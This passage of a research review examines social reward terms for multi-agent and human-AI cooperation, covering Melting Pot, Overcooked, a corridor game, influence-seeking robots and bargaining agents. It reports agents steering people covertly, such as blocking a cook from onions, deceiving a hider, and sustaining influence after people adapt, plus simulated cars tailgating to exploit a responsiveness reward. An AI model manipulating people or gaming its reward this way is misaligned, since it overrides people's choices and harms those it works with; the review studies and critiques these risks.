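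$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tested agents}} R_i.$$

In resident scenarios, the tested agents outnumber the strangers, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. In visitor scenarios, the tested agents are the minority and usually have to adapt to the others' customs. A universalisation scenario has no strangers and fills every place with copies of one agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

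*Melting Pot 2.0*, which has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, is designed to penalise fixed specialisation. It samples players at random with replacement, so the same agent can be picked more than once. Suppose training in Cleanup produced one cleaner and four agents that only eat, as generosity terms tend to do. The chance that five players drawn from this group include no cleaner is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. In universalisation mode, where all five players are copies of one agent, the group always fails, because five eaters would have no apples and five cleaners would never eat any.

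This could be one reason why Leibo and colleagues found, in the original benchmark, that agents trained on the group's collective reward often coped worse with new social situations than agents trained on their individual rewards. Collective reward is the same as a generosity weight of 1, so the result is a reason for caution about judging generosity by how well a group does in training.

The main score is flawed as a test of mixed rewards because it leaves out the background players' returns, so agents that drove them away from the apples could score very well. Melting Pot's designers suggest also measuring the background players' average return and how unequal their returns are. These measures are essential for testing an agent with an influence reward, since they show whether its influence came at the background players' expense.

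*CoDreamer* (2024) trained and tested agents on four Melting Pot games but left out the test scenarios with unfamiliar partners, because it was studying cooperation within a team. Its scores therefore don't measure how well the agents would do with such partners.

### What the contest entries could do

The organisers of a Melting Pot contest tested agents from 23 teams on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Most entries played 80 episodes of each scenario, and eight weaker ones played 20. In *Beyond the high score* (September 2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues asked whether the best entries had won by cooperating.

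The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. There were 16 possible demands, each either present or absent. Tešić and colleagues removed three that duplicated others and six that did not go with lower scores. For each of the remaining seven, their model estimates the probability θ that an entry has the matching ability. It also estimates a base chance ρ, which applies wherever a demand is absent. The expected score in scenario i, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

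$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big],$$

where δ is 1 if the scenario has demand j and 0 if it does not.

An entry with a base chance of 0.95, a reciprocity ability of 0.8 and a forgiveness ability of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.95⁵ × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.37, in a scenario that demands only those two abilities. Because the model multiplies these values, being good at one thing doesn't make up for being bad at another. Small differences in base chance also have a large effect. If a scenario makes none of the seven demands, the expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, but with a base chance of 0.90 it would be about 0.48.

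The program estimates an entry's abilities from its scores. It starts by treating every ability level as equally likely, then narrows the range to levels that would produce similar scores.

High-scoring entries tended to have more of some abilities, but some low-scoring entries were clearly better than some high-scoring ones at following conventions and at reciprocity. The entries barely differed in forgiveness, teaching or handling time pressure. The top entries stood out for their high base chance, meaning that they did especially well in scenarios that required none of these abilities. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used hand-written rules for particular games. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation wasn't beneficial.

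That conclusion is plausible, but the scores for individual abilities are less reliable. A high "reciprocity" score means that an entry did well in scenarios labelled as requiring reciprocity, but nobody checked whether its agents returned favours. Exactly the same scenarios were labelled as requiring teaching and sanctioning, so a high score for one could equally reflect the other. Some abilities were required in only a few scenarios, so their scores are very uncertain. The model also ignores differences between the games, so an entry that was bad at one game could appear to lack whatever ability that game's scenarios required.

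Predicting scores was also a modest test of the model. Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, fitted the model to 80 per cent of the blocks and predicted the rest. Because the split did not keep scenarios together, the model could have been fitted to other episodes of a scenario it was predicting. It still predicted the scores of several entries poorly, and the researchers interpreted profiles only where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

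The analysis doesn't relate the profiles to the rewards the entries were trained on, so it can't show which reward terms produce reciprocity or forgiveness. It does show that a high average over many scenarios can come from those that don't require cooperation. A test of a mixed reward should therefore report scores separately for scenarios where cooperation helps and those where it doesn't.

### Overcooked and training with varied partners

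The main alternative to adding social reward terms is to change the partners an agent trains with. Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. They carry onions to a pot, put the soup on a plate and deliver it, and both get the same reward for each delivery.

Because both cooks always receive the same reward r, two of the terms in a mixed reward don't change the best policy. A generosity term only scales r to (1 + η)r, and the inequality penalties are always zero. Only an influence term could change what the agents aim for. The cooks already have the same goal and have to work out who does what.

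Agents that practise only with copies of themselves often do badly with people, because their strategies depend on habits that only their copies have. Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in a cooking game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), and later researchers reused their five kitchen layouts and their recordings of people playing.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues proposed a remedy called fictitious co-play. The method first trains several agents, each starting from a different random seed and playing with copies of itself, and saves each agent at early, middle and late stages of training. It then trains a new agent to work with all of these saved versions, which no longer learn. The different seeds produce partners with different habits, and the early versions stand in for less skilled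 partners. No single routine works with all of them, so the new agent has to respond to what its partner is doing.

### New kitchens

Fictitious co-play prepares an agent for new partners in one kitchen. Jha and colleagues instead had an agent practise with copies of itself in many different kitchens, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ layouts, all solvable. They held back the five standard kitchens from this training, while agents using the rival methods trained in the kitchen where they would be tested.

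They then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two difficult kitchens. Each person played short rounds with several kinds of agent and rated each one. Agents trained across kitchens earned more with people than fictitious co-play did (p < 0.001), although they had never seen the kitchen before. They earned less than E3T, a method that makes the training partner act partly at random and also learns to predict its actions. But people preferred the agents trained across kitchens on all seven questions about the experience, and these agents bumped into them least often. (In the direct comparison of ratings with E3T, the difference that Jha and colleagues report as significant is for a version with extra practice in the test kitchen.)

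Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents gave way to people even when this lowered the reward somewhat, and that adapting to a player with a poor strategy can lower the score. So the agent that earns the most reward may not be the one people want to work with, and anyone who cares about that would have chosen the wrong agent by comparing collective return alone. In 100 newly generated kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T earned no reward, even with artificial partners.

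Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined the two kinds of variety. Their method, CECP, fills the last cell of what amounts to a small factorial test:

| Training partners | One kitchen | Many kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | Self-play | Cross-environment training |
| Varied saved partners | Fictitious co-play | CECP |

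In a simpler game, where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, all four methods worked with familiar partners and goal positions. When both the partners and the positions were new, cross-environment training earned about half as much as CECP, and the two methods trained on fixed positions failed.

Seventy-three people played Overcooked with CECP and five other kinds of agent, in random order, in the same two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used. CECP scored significantly higher with people than any of the others did, although four of those five had trained in these kitchens and CECP had not. People also rated CECP the most adaptable, and found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

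Combining varied partners and kitchens doesn't fully explain CECP's results, though. CECP also learns to predict what the game will look like at the next step, which requires it to anticipate its partner. Without this prediction, its scores with separately trained artificial partners were clearly lower, and Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Jha and colleagues to combine both kinds of variety using standard networks had not worked well. The human study did not test CECP without prediction, or either fictitious co-play or cross-environment training with it, so it can't separate the effect of prediction from that of the combination.

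CECP's partners were also not unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each method acted in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means they acted identically. CECP's partners averaged 0.30 in the five standard kitchens, about the same as those in fictitious co-play (0.31) and well below the 0.43 for a method designed to make partners differ. Meeting different partners in many different situations seems to be what matters.

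Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, give a reason to read all of these results cautiously. They suspected that agents fail with strangers mainly because strangers lead them into situations they have never practised. When they added such situations to training, most of the failures disappeared. They concluded that Overcooked is not a suitable test of coordination with new partners, and built a new version in which practising every situation is not enough. Training across kitchens exposes agents to many more situations, so its success in the old game may come more from broad practice than from understanding partners.

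Some evidence suggests that CECP does respond to its partner. In one kitchen, an agent holding an onion put it in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, and relied on the partner to fill that pot later. With a less trained partner, it carried the onion to the other pot to make sure that at least one soup got started. An agent earns an influence reward when its partner adapts to it, whereas training with varied partners teaches the agent to adapt to them.

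Varied training thus produces agents that work well with strangers, including people, without any influence or generosity term. But agents in Overcooked share a reward, so they have no incentive to defect. In Cleanup, a selfish agent trained with many kinds of partner would still earn more by staying in the orchard, and its experience might only make it better at spotting which partners will clean for it. To test whether a mixed reward helps with strangers in a social dilemma, a researcher should train all eight reward conditions twice, once with a fixed group and once with varied partners. Otherwise, the researcher could credit the mixed reward with an improvement that varied partners would have produced with the task reward alone.

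## How people fare with agents trained to influence them

The agents that cooked with people in the last section had no influence term in their reward, so those tests can't show how people respond to one. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024) came closer to showing this in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*. They added a measure of influence called transfer entropy to the task reward and tested the agents with people, first on a screen and then with a physical robot. A journal accepted the final version in March 2026.

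### A reward for responding to the partner

Transfer entropy measures how much a partner's past helps to predict an agent's next action, over and above the agent's own past. For agent k and partner j, the training reward is

$$r_k + w\,\big[H(a_k \mid \text{k's history}) - H(a_k \mid \text{k's history, j's history})\big].$$

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty about k's next action a_k in bits. Suppose k can step left, step right or go straight. If all three seem equally likely to someone who can't see j, the first entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If k, after seeing what j did, steps left with probability 0.9 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.05, the second entropy is 0.57 bits. The transfer entropy is the difference, about 1.02 bits. An agent that always steps left earns nothing, because its moves are just as predictable without knowledge of j.

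Information flows from the partner's past actions to the agent's current action, so the term rewards the agent for responding to its partner. The KL-based influence reward instead rewards the agent when its partner responds to it. Jiang and colleagues call a positive w "boosting influence", but it boosts the partner's influence on the agent.

They expect the partner to change as well, because a responsive agent is easier to read, which helps its partner adjust. This fits their measurements, in which an agent without the term averaged 0.75 bits of transfer entropy when its partner had the positive term and 0.56 when its partner had no term either. The responsive agent may therefore gain influence as a side effect, but its reward doesn't depend on that.

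### The corridor game

Two players start at opposite ends of a grid 11 rows long and five columns wide. Each has a randomly chosen goal, either to meet the other player or to pass, and neither knows the other's goal. On every turn, both move one row forward and choose to step left, step right or go straight. After five turns they reach the same row, where they meet if they are in the same column and pass otherwise. A player gets 10 points for achieving its goal and loses 10 for failing.

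Players with the same goal succeed or fail together, and when their goals differ, exactly one succeeds. Two players who move at random meet 20 per cent of the time. When they share a goal, they therefore succeed 20 per cent of the time if both want to meet and 80 per cent if both want to pass, which averages to half of their shared-goal rounds.

Jiang and colleagues trained each pair of agents for 30,000 rounds and repeated this six times. They set w to 10 for "positive" agents, −10 for "negative" agents and 0 for ordinary ones.

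| Pair | Success with shared goals | Success of each agent with opposing goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 63.50% | 48%, 52% |
| Ordinary, positive | 76.97% | 63%, 37% |
| Positive, positive | 91.72% | 50%, 50% |
| Ordinary, negative | 51.39% | 51%, 49% |
| Positive, negative | 65.50% | 43%, 57% |
| Negative, negative | 49.70% | 50%, 50% |

Two positive agents cooperated far better than two ordinary ones, while two negative agents did no better than chance. A positive agent paired with an ordinary one still raised their shared success, but it won only 37 per cent of the rounds in which their goals conflicted. Larger values of w made both effects stronger.

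Jiang and colleagues call the positive agent altruistic and think this suits a robot, which they believe should give way when its goals conflict with a person's. But the agent's reward doesn't depend on what its partner earns, so it isn't generous in the way an agent with a generosity weight is. It probably loses because its partner can predict what it will do, and a hostile partner could exploit that just as easily.

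It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from responsiveness. The researchers paired trained agents with simple rule-following players that were absent from their training. Positive agents succeeded in 70 to 76 per cent of shared-goal rounds and ordinary agents in 43 to 45 per cent. But negative agents, which should have cooperated worst, succeeded in 60 to 70 per cent. The negative agents were not clearly less responsive, either. When paired with ordinary agents, they averaged 0.64 bits of transfer entropy, compared with 0.44 for their partners.

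A control experiment raises another doubt. In this game, the first entropy in the formula was always at its maximum of 1.585 bits in trained agents. If it had been constant throughout training, rewarding agents only for a low second entropy would have favoured the same behaviour as rewarding the full measure. But pairs rewarded only for a low second entropy succeeded in 67 per cent of shared-goal rounds. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the full measure is needed. The result could also be because the first entropy varied during training, or because the two rewards were on different scales.

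### People in the corridor

Twenty-six people played the game on a computer, 100 rounds against each of the three kinds of agent, in random order. All three agents had trained with an ordinary partner, which the researchers used as a model of a typical person. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means people succeeded less often with the first agent named than with the second.

| Comparison | Shared goals | Opposing goals |
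|---|---|---|
| Negative against positive | 0.80 (p = 0.022) | 0.87 (p = 0.21) |
| Ordinary against positive | 0.92 (p = 0.62) | 0.86 (p = 0.17) |
| Negative against ordinary | 0.87 (p = 0.20) | 1.01 (p = 0.99) |

The only significant difference, a modest one, is between the positive and negative agents when goals were shared. The odds ratio was 0.80, so someone who succeeded in 65 per cent of those rounds with the positive agent would succeed in about 60 per cent with the negative agent. In the simulations, the odds ratio for the same comparison was 0.44, which would mean a fall from 65 to 45 per cent.

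People did not do significantly better with the positive agent than with the ordinary one, which is the comparison a designer needs when deciding whether to add the positive term. The one significant result could therefore be due as much to harm from the negative term as to any benefit from the positive one. Still, people did slightly better with the positive agent than with either alternative in both kinds of round, as the simulations predicted, so a larger study might find a small benefit.

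After playing each agent, participants answered a short survey. They rated the positive agent as slightly easier to read and more human-like, but none of the differences was significant. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people were at most moderately aware of the agents' influence. That is plausible, although a survey of 26 people could easily miss a real difference. The researchers had also told participants that one opponent might be a real person, which could have affected their answers.

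For the physical test, the researchers ran the positive and negative policies on a Fetch robot, which has wheels and a roughly human-like upper body. Twenty-one people walked towards it along a 6.5 by 2.5 metre space, for 80 rounds with each policy, trying either to stop in front of it or to pass. When goals were shared, people again did better with the positive robot, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (odds ratio 0.81, p = 0.057).

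With opposing goals, the difference was not significant (p = 0.51), and its direction is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues write that people did slightly better against the negative robot, but their odds ratio of 0.93, read the same way as their other figures, means that people did slightly worse.

Nobody walked towards an ordinary robot, so this experiment can't show whether the positive term helps people. Physical movement also made the scoring less reliable, because a person who stopped at a comfortable distance might believe they had met the robot while the computer recorded a pass.

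### When responsiveness causes collisions

Jiang and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive on a three-lane motorway among rule-following cars. They tried weights from −10 to 10 and trained 30 cars at each weight. The task reward changed little for weights between about −2 and 2. As the weight rose further, the cars drove faster, left smaller gaps to the car in front and had more collisions.

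The researchers' explanation is that a car may speed up behind another to make it change lanes. Their measurements also show that transfer entropy rises when cars are close together, which suggests a simpler reason. A tailgating car has to react constantly, so an agent can earn a reward for responsiveness by getting into situations that demand a response. Negative weights made the cars more cautious, but below about −4 they too had more collisions because they began to ignore the traffic.

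The same reward term made an agent yield in the corridor and drive aggressively on the road. Adding a generosity term would make the agent's reward account for harm to others in both settings, but no one has tested the two terms together in these games.

### Influence learned from recorded play

An agent can learn to influence people even when its reward has no term for influence. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked. The only reward was for the task, and the agents never practised with a person or a simulator.

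The method joins pieces of different recordings. In one, a player picks up a plate by mistake and leaves it on the counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, picks it up and serves the soup. Training gives a high value to situations in which a plate lies near the partner, because reward tends to follow. It then passes that value back, slightly discounted, to actions that lead to such situations. If serving the soup is worth 20 points and the discount factor is 0.99, putting a plate next to the partner becomes worth up to 19.8 points, even if nobody in the recordings did so on purpose. The learning algorithm also lowers its estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data, since it can't test them.

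Hong and colleagues changed the scoring so that people playing in the usual way would do badly. A soup earned double if the human player delivered it in one kitchen, or if it contained only tomatoes in another. The training data came from 20 ordinary recordings and five in which one player had a small extra reward, unknown to the other player, for moving ingredients to the counters.

Ten people then played with the agents in 30 rounds of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. The agents scored higher than agents that copied all the recorded players, agents that copied only the ten best recordings, and agents trained by fictitious co-play. In one round, the agent left a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner put down an onion, took the plate and served the soup.

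A second version also used its partner's recent moves to estimate what the partner was trying to do. In kitchens where players could get in each other's way and tomato soups were again worth double, this agent learned to stand between a person and the onions. Once the person turned towards the tomatoes, it went back to its own work. It earned more with the same ten people than the alternatives did, including an agent that saw the same recent moves but didn't learn a separate estimate of the partner's strategy.

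To check that this agent wasn't simply a better cook, the researchers paired each agent with a scripted player that always went for onions. All the agents earned about the same reward, which is good evidence that the extra reward with people came from changing what those people did. The researchers also point out that reward was higher in the last 100 steps of a round than in the first 100, but that is weaker evidence because the pots start empty and no soup is ready to deliver for a while.

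The main results are about reward, and don't show whether people noticed the agent blocking them or minded it. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one that is wrong about what people want will steer them just as effectively towards something they don't want.

### Steering people into revealing their goals

A helper that doesn't know what a person wants can try to find out through its own actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that does this by planning ahead. The robot isn't rewarded for influence, but when it compares possible futures, it prefers those in which the person's next action would be informative about what they want.

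Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to be making a salad or a stew. If the person fetches a tomato, the robot learns nothing, because both recipes use one. But once the kale is ready, a person making a salad might put it in the bowl with probability 0.9, and a person making a stew with probability 0.1. If the person uses the bowl, the robot's confidence in the salad rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Ghose and colleagues call such a situation a critical decision point. They find these points by measuring how much the person's likely next actions differ between possible goals.

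The robot gets the person to reveal which dish they are making by doing the general work itself. It fetches the spoon, collects water and gathers ingredients that several dishes need, which leaves the person with the steps specific to their dish. The robot's actions are likely to be useful even if it has guessed the wrong dish.

In simulation, the robot and a simulated cook took turns preparing 30 recipes, which needed 18.7 steps on average.

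| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Seeks decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Chooses the action expected to change its beliefs most | 7.02 |
| Seeks decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Acts on its current best guess of the goal | 11.0 |

Looking for informative moments wasn't enough. With the method that ignores the history, the robot had no record of earlier steps and chose combinations of items that no recipe used.

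Ghose and colleagues also applied the method to hide-and-seek, where the robot tried to infer which route a hider was following. The robot let itself be seen, which made the hider flee towards a decision point. It then moved out of sight, so the hider returned to its original route and revealed where it was going. On four simulated maps, this robot caught the hider faster than one that searched at random or one that only chased it.

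Neither task involved outside participants. One of the researchers played the human in the trials with real robots. These included two cooking sessions, in which the method needed one and three extra steps, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives. The method assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and never change their minds, and that the robot starts with a complete list of possible goals. Real cooks might ignore the hints, or be annoyed that the robot keeps leaving the decisive steps to them.

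### Does all coordination need influence?

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, argue that robots will inevitably influence the people around them, and often need to. A self-driving car that edges into a lane gets other drivers to make room. People also learn to drive more aggressively around a car that always yields. An agent trained with w set to zero therefore still influences people, but it gets no separate reward for doing so.

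Much of this argument is convincing. Two people can't get past each other in a corridor unless at least one of them responds to the other, and Hong and colleagues' agents learned to use influence simply because it increased the task reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the related point that a system that can easily change people's behaviour will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends on what they do.

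But this doesn't justify rewarding influence. An agent can coordinate by adapting to its partner, as agents trained with varied partners do. When influence helps with the task, the task reward already reinforces it. An additional bonus matters most when influence helps little with the task, which is also when people have the least to gain from it.

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential if it earns the robot more reward than its initial policy and leads the person to behave differently. A policy can meet this definition whether it leaves the person better or worse off.

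In the first experiments, a simulated car received more reward the more it slowed a human driver, and drivers scored points for making progress, so people were worse off by design. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a motorway, at a junction and at a roundabout. The drivers first practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so any later improvement was unlikely to come from learning the controls.

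At first the car often slowed people down, but by the end the online group passed it more often and the drivers made more progress (p < 0.001 for both). The online group's change was not significant at the roundabout, where people rarely yielded even at the start. People had learned to ignore or avoid a robot whose influence worked against them. This result supports the earlier argument that repeated contact protects people from unhelpful messages, and extends it to physical actions.

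Researchers have also looked for ways round that protection. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) found that robots designed to act less predictably kept their influence for longer. The later framework has the robot learn how a person adapts and plan for it. In studies with 11 people and a drone and 20 people in simulated cars, it maintained influence better than existing methods over more than 25 interactions. This could be useful in a car meant to calm a dangerous driver, but it removes people's main defence against a car meant only to get ahead.

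### When influence becomes manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* distinguishes manipulation from other influence by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, so intent doesn't require human-like thought. By that standard, the robot that seeks decision points acts with intent, since it compares possible futures by what the person would reveal in each. The positive corridor agent is a weaker case, because its reward never depended on changing its partner.

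Three practical tests of whether an agent's influence is acceptable are whether people notice it, whether they benefit from it, and whether they would accept it if told about it.

The most influential definition of manipulation is "hidden influence", but whether people notice an agent's influence is an imperfect test for it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts that more covertness usually means more manipulation but warns against relying too closely on covertness. In the corridor study, participants barely distinguished the agents, yet the positive agent hid nothing and made itself easier to predict. People walking down a real corridor also rarely notice the small sidesteps that prevent a collision. Conversely, a person who sees an agent standing in front of the onions may still not know why it is there, and seeing it doesn't give them a way past.

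Whether people benefit from an agent's influence depends on who defines the benefit. In the tomato kitchen, Hong and colleagues wrote the scoring, so more tomato soup was better by definition. Suppose a cook in a real kitchen values onion soup at 20 points and tomato soup at 10, but the agent's reward has these values reversed. Each time the agent blocks the onions and the cook makes tomato soup instead, the agent's score rises by 10 and the cook loses 10. The training program would record this as successful influence.

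The last test is whether the influence would still work if the agent explained it. An agent could say that it is leaving a plate nearby because its partner is closer to the serving counter, and the partner would probably still use the plate. The cooking robot could explain that it is waiting to see where the kale goes. But the hide-and-seek robot's trick works only while the hider believes that nobody is watching. That is fair in a game where both players expect tricks, but it would be much harder to defend in a shopping assistant trying to find out the most a customer would pay.

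Researchers could measure this by explaining an agent's strategy to half the participants. If the agent no longer influenced those participants, or if they asked for a different agent, that would suggest the influence had relied on their not knowing the strategy. Neither the corridor study nor the Overcooked tests reported such a comparison. Testers did rate or compare the empowerment copilot and the coding assistant, but liking an agent doesn't show that they would accept its strategy if someone explained it.

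A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people an agent influences. A driver might happily accept a navigation system that steers other cars out of the way, but their drivers haven't agreed to be steered.

### What a prosocial term would prevent

The car in Sagheb and colleagues' first experiments shows what generosity can fix. Write v for the person's speed and C for a collision, which is 1 if there is one and 0 if not. The car's task reward was −v − 10C. The person's was v − 100C, leaving out a penalty for driving off the road. If the car also received a share η of the person's reward, its training reward would be

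$$-(1-\eta)\,v - (10 + 100\,\eta)\,C.$$

At η = 0.5, the car would still gain by slowing the person down, though half as much, and it would lose 60 points in a collision instead of 10. At η = 1 it would have no reason to slow the person at all, and above 1 it would gain by letting them go faster. A moderate generosity weight therefore makes the car safer but doesn't stop it from getting in the way. A penalty for being behind could make things worse, since a car that is behind can narrow the gap by holding the other driver back.

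A generous agent helps a person only as well as it measures what that person wants. If the soup values were reversed, a more generous agent would block the onions more persistently, because the cook's loss would increase its reward.

Even with a correct measure, generosity can increase steering. Suppose that when the agent blocks someone's path, the agent loses 2 points and the person gains 3. A selfish agent leaves the path open, but one with η above 2/3 blocks it, which benefits the person without giving them a say.

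The mixed reward also doesn't depend on what the person knows. One agent might tell its partner that tomato soup is worth double, while another silently blocks the onions. If both approaches lead to the same soups, the agents receive the same generosity reward and inequality penalties. If blocking works slightly faster, training will favour it. Preventing that would require a separate rule about how the agent may influence people, such as a ban on obstructing them or a requirement to explain itself first.

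## How people fare with generous and fair agents

The corridor agents had an influence-related term in their reward but no generosity term. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested the opposite case in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. They trained selfish and generous agents in Coins, had people play with them, and looked at which ones people preferred.

### Warmth, skill and choosing a partner

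The agents' generosity came from a social value orientation, the angle from psychology described earlier. In this version the angle sets the weights in a sum:

$$\text{training reward} = r_{\text{own}}\cos\theta + r_{\text{partner}}\sin\theta.$$

An agent with θ = 0° is selfish. At 45° the two weights are equal, so the agent has the same preferences as one with a generosity weight η of 1. The researchers also varied skill. A "steady" agent always followed its trained policy, while a "trembling" one made a random move half the time. Combining the two angles with the two skill levels gave four agents.

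| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Payoffs | Ordinary Coins | 2 points added to every payoff | Same as Study 2 |
| Rounds | 12, three with each agent | 12, three with each agent | One with a single agent, then one more |
| Measure of preference | Comparing two agents on a five-point scale | Same as Study 1 | Choosing to play the last round with the agent or alone |

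Participants earned money for their points. After each one-minute round with an agent, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent it seemed. The researchers combined the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score.

People rated generous agents as much warmer than selfish ones. In Study 1, generous agents averaged 2.52 for warmth and selfish ones 0.75, on a five-point scale starting at 0, and the other studies found similar gaps. Skill affected competence scores less than generosity affected warmth scores (2.53 for steady agents and 2.00 for trembling ones).

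In Study 3, each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds that someone would play with the agent again by 2.10, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 68 per cent. Competence made no significant difference (p = 0.88). The next table shows how well different information predicted people's preferences, using a version of R² in which higher is better. The statistical models differ between studies, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

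| Information used | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's score | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 |
| Which agents the participant met | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.188 |
| Warmth and competence ratings | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.242 |

Warmth still predicted choices in Study 3 when the model also included the score. An increase of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds by 2.27, compared with 1.47 for the score.

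This doesn't show that people gave up money to play with a nicer partner. The screen displayed the last three coins collected but no running total, so participants had only a rough idea of their score. Their warmth ratings may have summed up how they had seen the agent behave, and that behaviour helps predict the next round's earnings. In Study 3, a participant got 2 points whenever the agent picked up a coin of its own colour. When the agent took a coin of the participant's colour, the participant got nothing and lost the chance to collect that coin for 3 points. A clearer test would offer people a choice between a warm partner and a colder one with whom they would earn more.

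In the first two studies, people slightly preferred agents they considered less competent, once the model accounted for warmth. McKee and colleagues had not expected this. One possible reason is that a more skilled selfish agent is better at taking people's coins, and people did prefer the trembling selfish agent to the steady one.

Generous agents were still open to exploitation. One participant admitted to stealing coins from a generous agent because it was easy, and felt bad about it. Another tried not to take many. Guilt may have limited the exploitation, but a few comments aren't enough to tell by how much.

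### Bargaining with competitive and fair agents

Deal or No Deal is a bargaining game in which, unlike in Coins, a player can't earn points without its partner's consent. The two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. They take turns proposing a split, for up to ten turns in total, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal.

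Both players can do well because they value different things. Suppose there are two books, three hats and a ball. One player values each book at 4 and the ball at 2, and the other values each hat at 3 and the ball at 1. If the first takes the books and the ball and the second takes the hats, the first earns 10 and the second earns 9.

Li and colleagues trained more than 100 agents for this game without human data in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023). These agents planned ahead by simulating possible offers and replies. The researchers then had agents play one another and picked two that earned the most for themselves, one that produced the highest total, and one that produced the least inequality. They added an independent agent that had learned by playing itself and did not plan ahead.

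In 547 games, 129 people played against these five agents for real money. Pairs of people also played 483 games with each other.

| Agent | Person's average | Agent's average | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |
| Another person | 6.93 | – | 6.93 |

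The independent agent earned the most for itself, but people earned about a point less with it than with another person. Li and colleagues conclude that only pairings with the fair agent reached social welfare comparable to that of two people. The fair agent's lead over the cooperative agent is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average of both players overlap (6.34 to 7.01 with the fair agent, 6.11 to 6.75 with the cooperative one). Even the cooperative agent's interval slightly overlaps the one for two people, which is 6.72 to 7.14.

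The name "fair" describes how that agent did against other agents. With people, it had the largest gap in average payoffs of all five, 1.41 points in the person's favour. It had no fairness penalty in its planning either. Both the fair and the cooperative agent judged possible deals by their Nash product,

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where u is what a player gets from the deal and d is what it gets without one, which is zero here. A deal worth 6 to each player scores 36, one worth 10 and 2 scores only 20, and one worth 9 and 8 scores 72. The product therefore favours deals that are good for both sides, even if they are slightly unequal.

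One agent, Competitive 1, planned with a penalty for inequality and had the lowest average payoffs for both sides. The agents also differed in other ways, so the penalty may not be the cause. But including one doesn't guarantee that people will do well with an agent.

### Why selfish negotiators can lose out

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, put the inequality penalties into the training reward. Their agents played the same kind of game by exchanging messages in English. The penalties follow the Fehr–Schmidt formula, with weight a for being behind and b for being ahead. The paper describes four settings:

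| a | b | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Selfish: points for itself |
| 1 | 0 | Points for itself, without falling behind |
| 0 | −1 | Points for itself, and to be ahead |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Fair: points for itself, with no gap either way |

The researchers trained agents with the first and last settings. In the standard procedure, a model learns to imitate recorded negotiations between people, and a copy of it then practises against this imitator to learn to earn more reward. But nearly 80 per cent of the recorded conversations ended in a deal, so the imitator is far too agreeable. In one practice conversation, it accepted a deal worth 0 points to itself and 8 to the selfish agent. The selfish agent therefore learns that it never has to compromise, but the people it later negotiates with would rather walk away than accept such one-sided deals.

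Chawla and colleagues therefore varied the practice partner as well as the reward, which gave six agents. Some practised with the imitator, and others with a fair or selfish agent that had already trained against the imitator. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, with no points for either side. Each of the six agents then negotiated with about 100 people.

| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Total | No deal |
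|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5% |
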